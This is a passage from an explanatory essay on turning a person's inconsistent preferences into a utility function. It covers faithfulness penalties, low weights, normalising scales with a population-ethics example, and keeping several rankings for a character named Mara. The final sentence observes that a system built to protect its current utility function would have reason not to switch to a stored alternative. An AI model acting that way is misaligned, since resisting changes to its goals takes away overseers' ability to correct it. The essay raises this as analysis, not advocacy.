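One remedy is a penalty for moving away from the starting point, such as the faithfulness term. Freivogel's results show that this can work. With systematicity fixed at 0.20, raising the weight of faithfulness from 0.10 to 0.25 lowered the share of pairs reaching the same equilibrium from 31% to 24%. The penalty seems to have kept people apart, though the number of end points hardly changed.

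The penalty protects whatever preferences Mara started with. If it counts every answer equally, it penalises her as much for changing an answer that resulted from question order as for giving up her strongest conviction. Making the penalty proportional to the strength of each preference would help with weak and accidental answers, but it would protect firm prejudices most.

In the interview, Armstrong suggests another way to keep the result tied to the starting values. Mara could aim for what she, her idealised self, and her idealised self's idealised self would all think good. Her present self would then have to approve of the result, however long the series. But each additional self would have to approve too, so a long series might leave very little that they all think good.

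#### Low weights instead of deletion

A weak preference kept at a low weight can still affect the choice between outcomes that differ little on stronger preferences. Armstrong gives the example of a person who wants as many of 100 people as possible to smile, but finds it creepy if more than 94 do. He puts the two preferences on a common scale by dividing each by the difference between its best and average values. The second preference then needs only about 0.4% of the first one's weight to change the best number of smiles from 100 to 94.

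The result is very different if we reverse both preferences, so that the person dislikes smiles but likes it when more than 94 people smile. Until the second preference has nearly twice the weight of the first, the best number of smiles is 0, as if the procedure had deleted the second preference. So whether a low weight preserves anything in practice depends on the shape of the preferences as well as the weight.

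A preference with a low weight can also have far too much influence on the result. In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord consider people who are unsure which theory of population ethics is true and choose the option with the highest expected moral value. They show that as the number of lives at stake grows, this method pushes people towards the options that rank highest under total utilitarianism and some related views, even if they think those views are unlikely. The weights there are probabilities rather than strengths of preference, but the same thing can happen in a weighted sum of preferences.

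For example, suppose someone gives a weight of 0.05 to total well-being and 0.95 to average well-being, and must choose between N people at a level of 10 and three times as many people at a level of 5. The second option is better by 5N in total and worse by 5 on average. The weighted difference is 0.05 × 5N − 0.95 × 5, which is positive when N is greater than 19. In choices like this one that affect more than a few dozen people, total well-being determines the result even though it has only 5% of the weight.

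Putting both preferences on a common scale prevents this, but the result then depends on the scale. In the population example, Armstrong measures each preference by the difference between the best and the worst that the person could bring about. A reader objected that this makes her values depend on how powerful she is. Controlling the universe rather than an ordinary share of it might multiply the range of total pleasure by 8 billion, but multiply the range for a preference with strongly diminishing returns by only 2 or 100. Dividing by these ranges would make a given amount of pleasure count for far less in the powerful person's utility function than in an ordinary person's, even if both cared about the same things. Armstrong proposed basing the scale on what the person could realistically do and fixing it once, and defended this only as better than the alternatives he knew. *Relative exchange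 rate between preferences* recommends copying the trade-offs that people actually make, which would settle the weights and the scales together.

#### Keeping several utility functions

The remaining remedy is to allow more than one function per person. In the example with eight patterns, we could give each consistent person her own ranking and give a person with a cycle every ranking that overturns just one of her answers. Mara would get three rankings: F, J, S; S, F, J; and J, S, F. Someone with the opposite cycle would get the other three. All eight patterns then lead to different results, which preserves the full 3 bits, including the half bit lost by requiring a single ranking.

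This leaves Mara without advice, because each plan comes first in one of her three rankings. Armstrong's person would have the same trouble if she kept total well-being, equality and her examples as separate functions. The enormous population is better on the first two and the happy one is better on the third, so the three functions together don't rank either population above the other. She could still reject a future that does worse than another on all three. That may be enough to avoid a disaster, but it doesn't make the choices people find hardest any easier.

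Someone who has to act can choose one function from the set and store the others. Mara might follow the ranking F, J, S this year and look at the other two again if her father's health improves. The stored rankings would keep the information missing from the one she acts on. But a stored ranking is useful only if somebody may later switch to it. Armstrong wants a utility function partly because it won't change, and a system built to protect its current function would have a reason not to switch.
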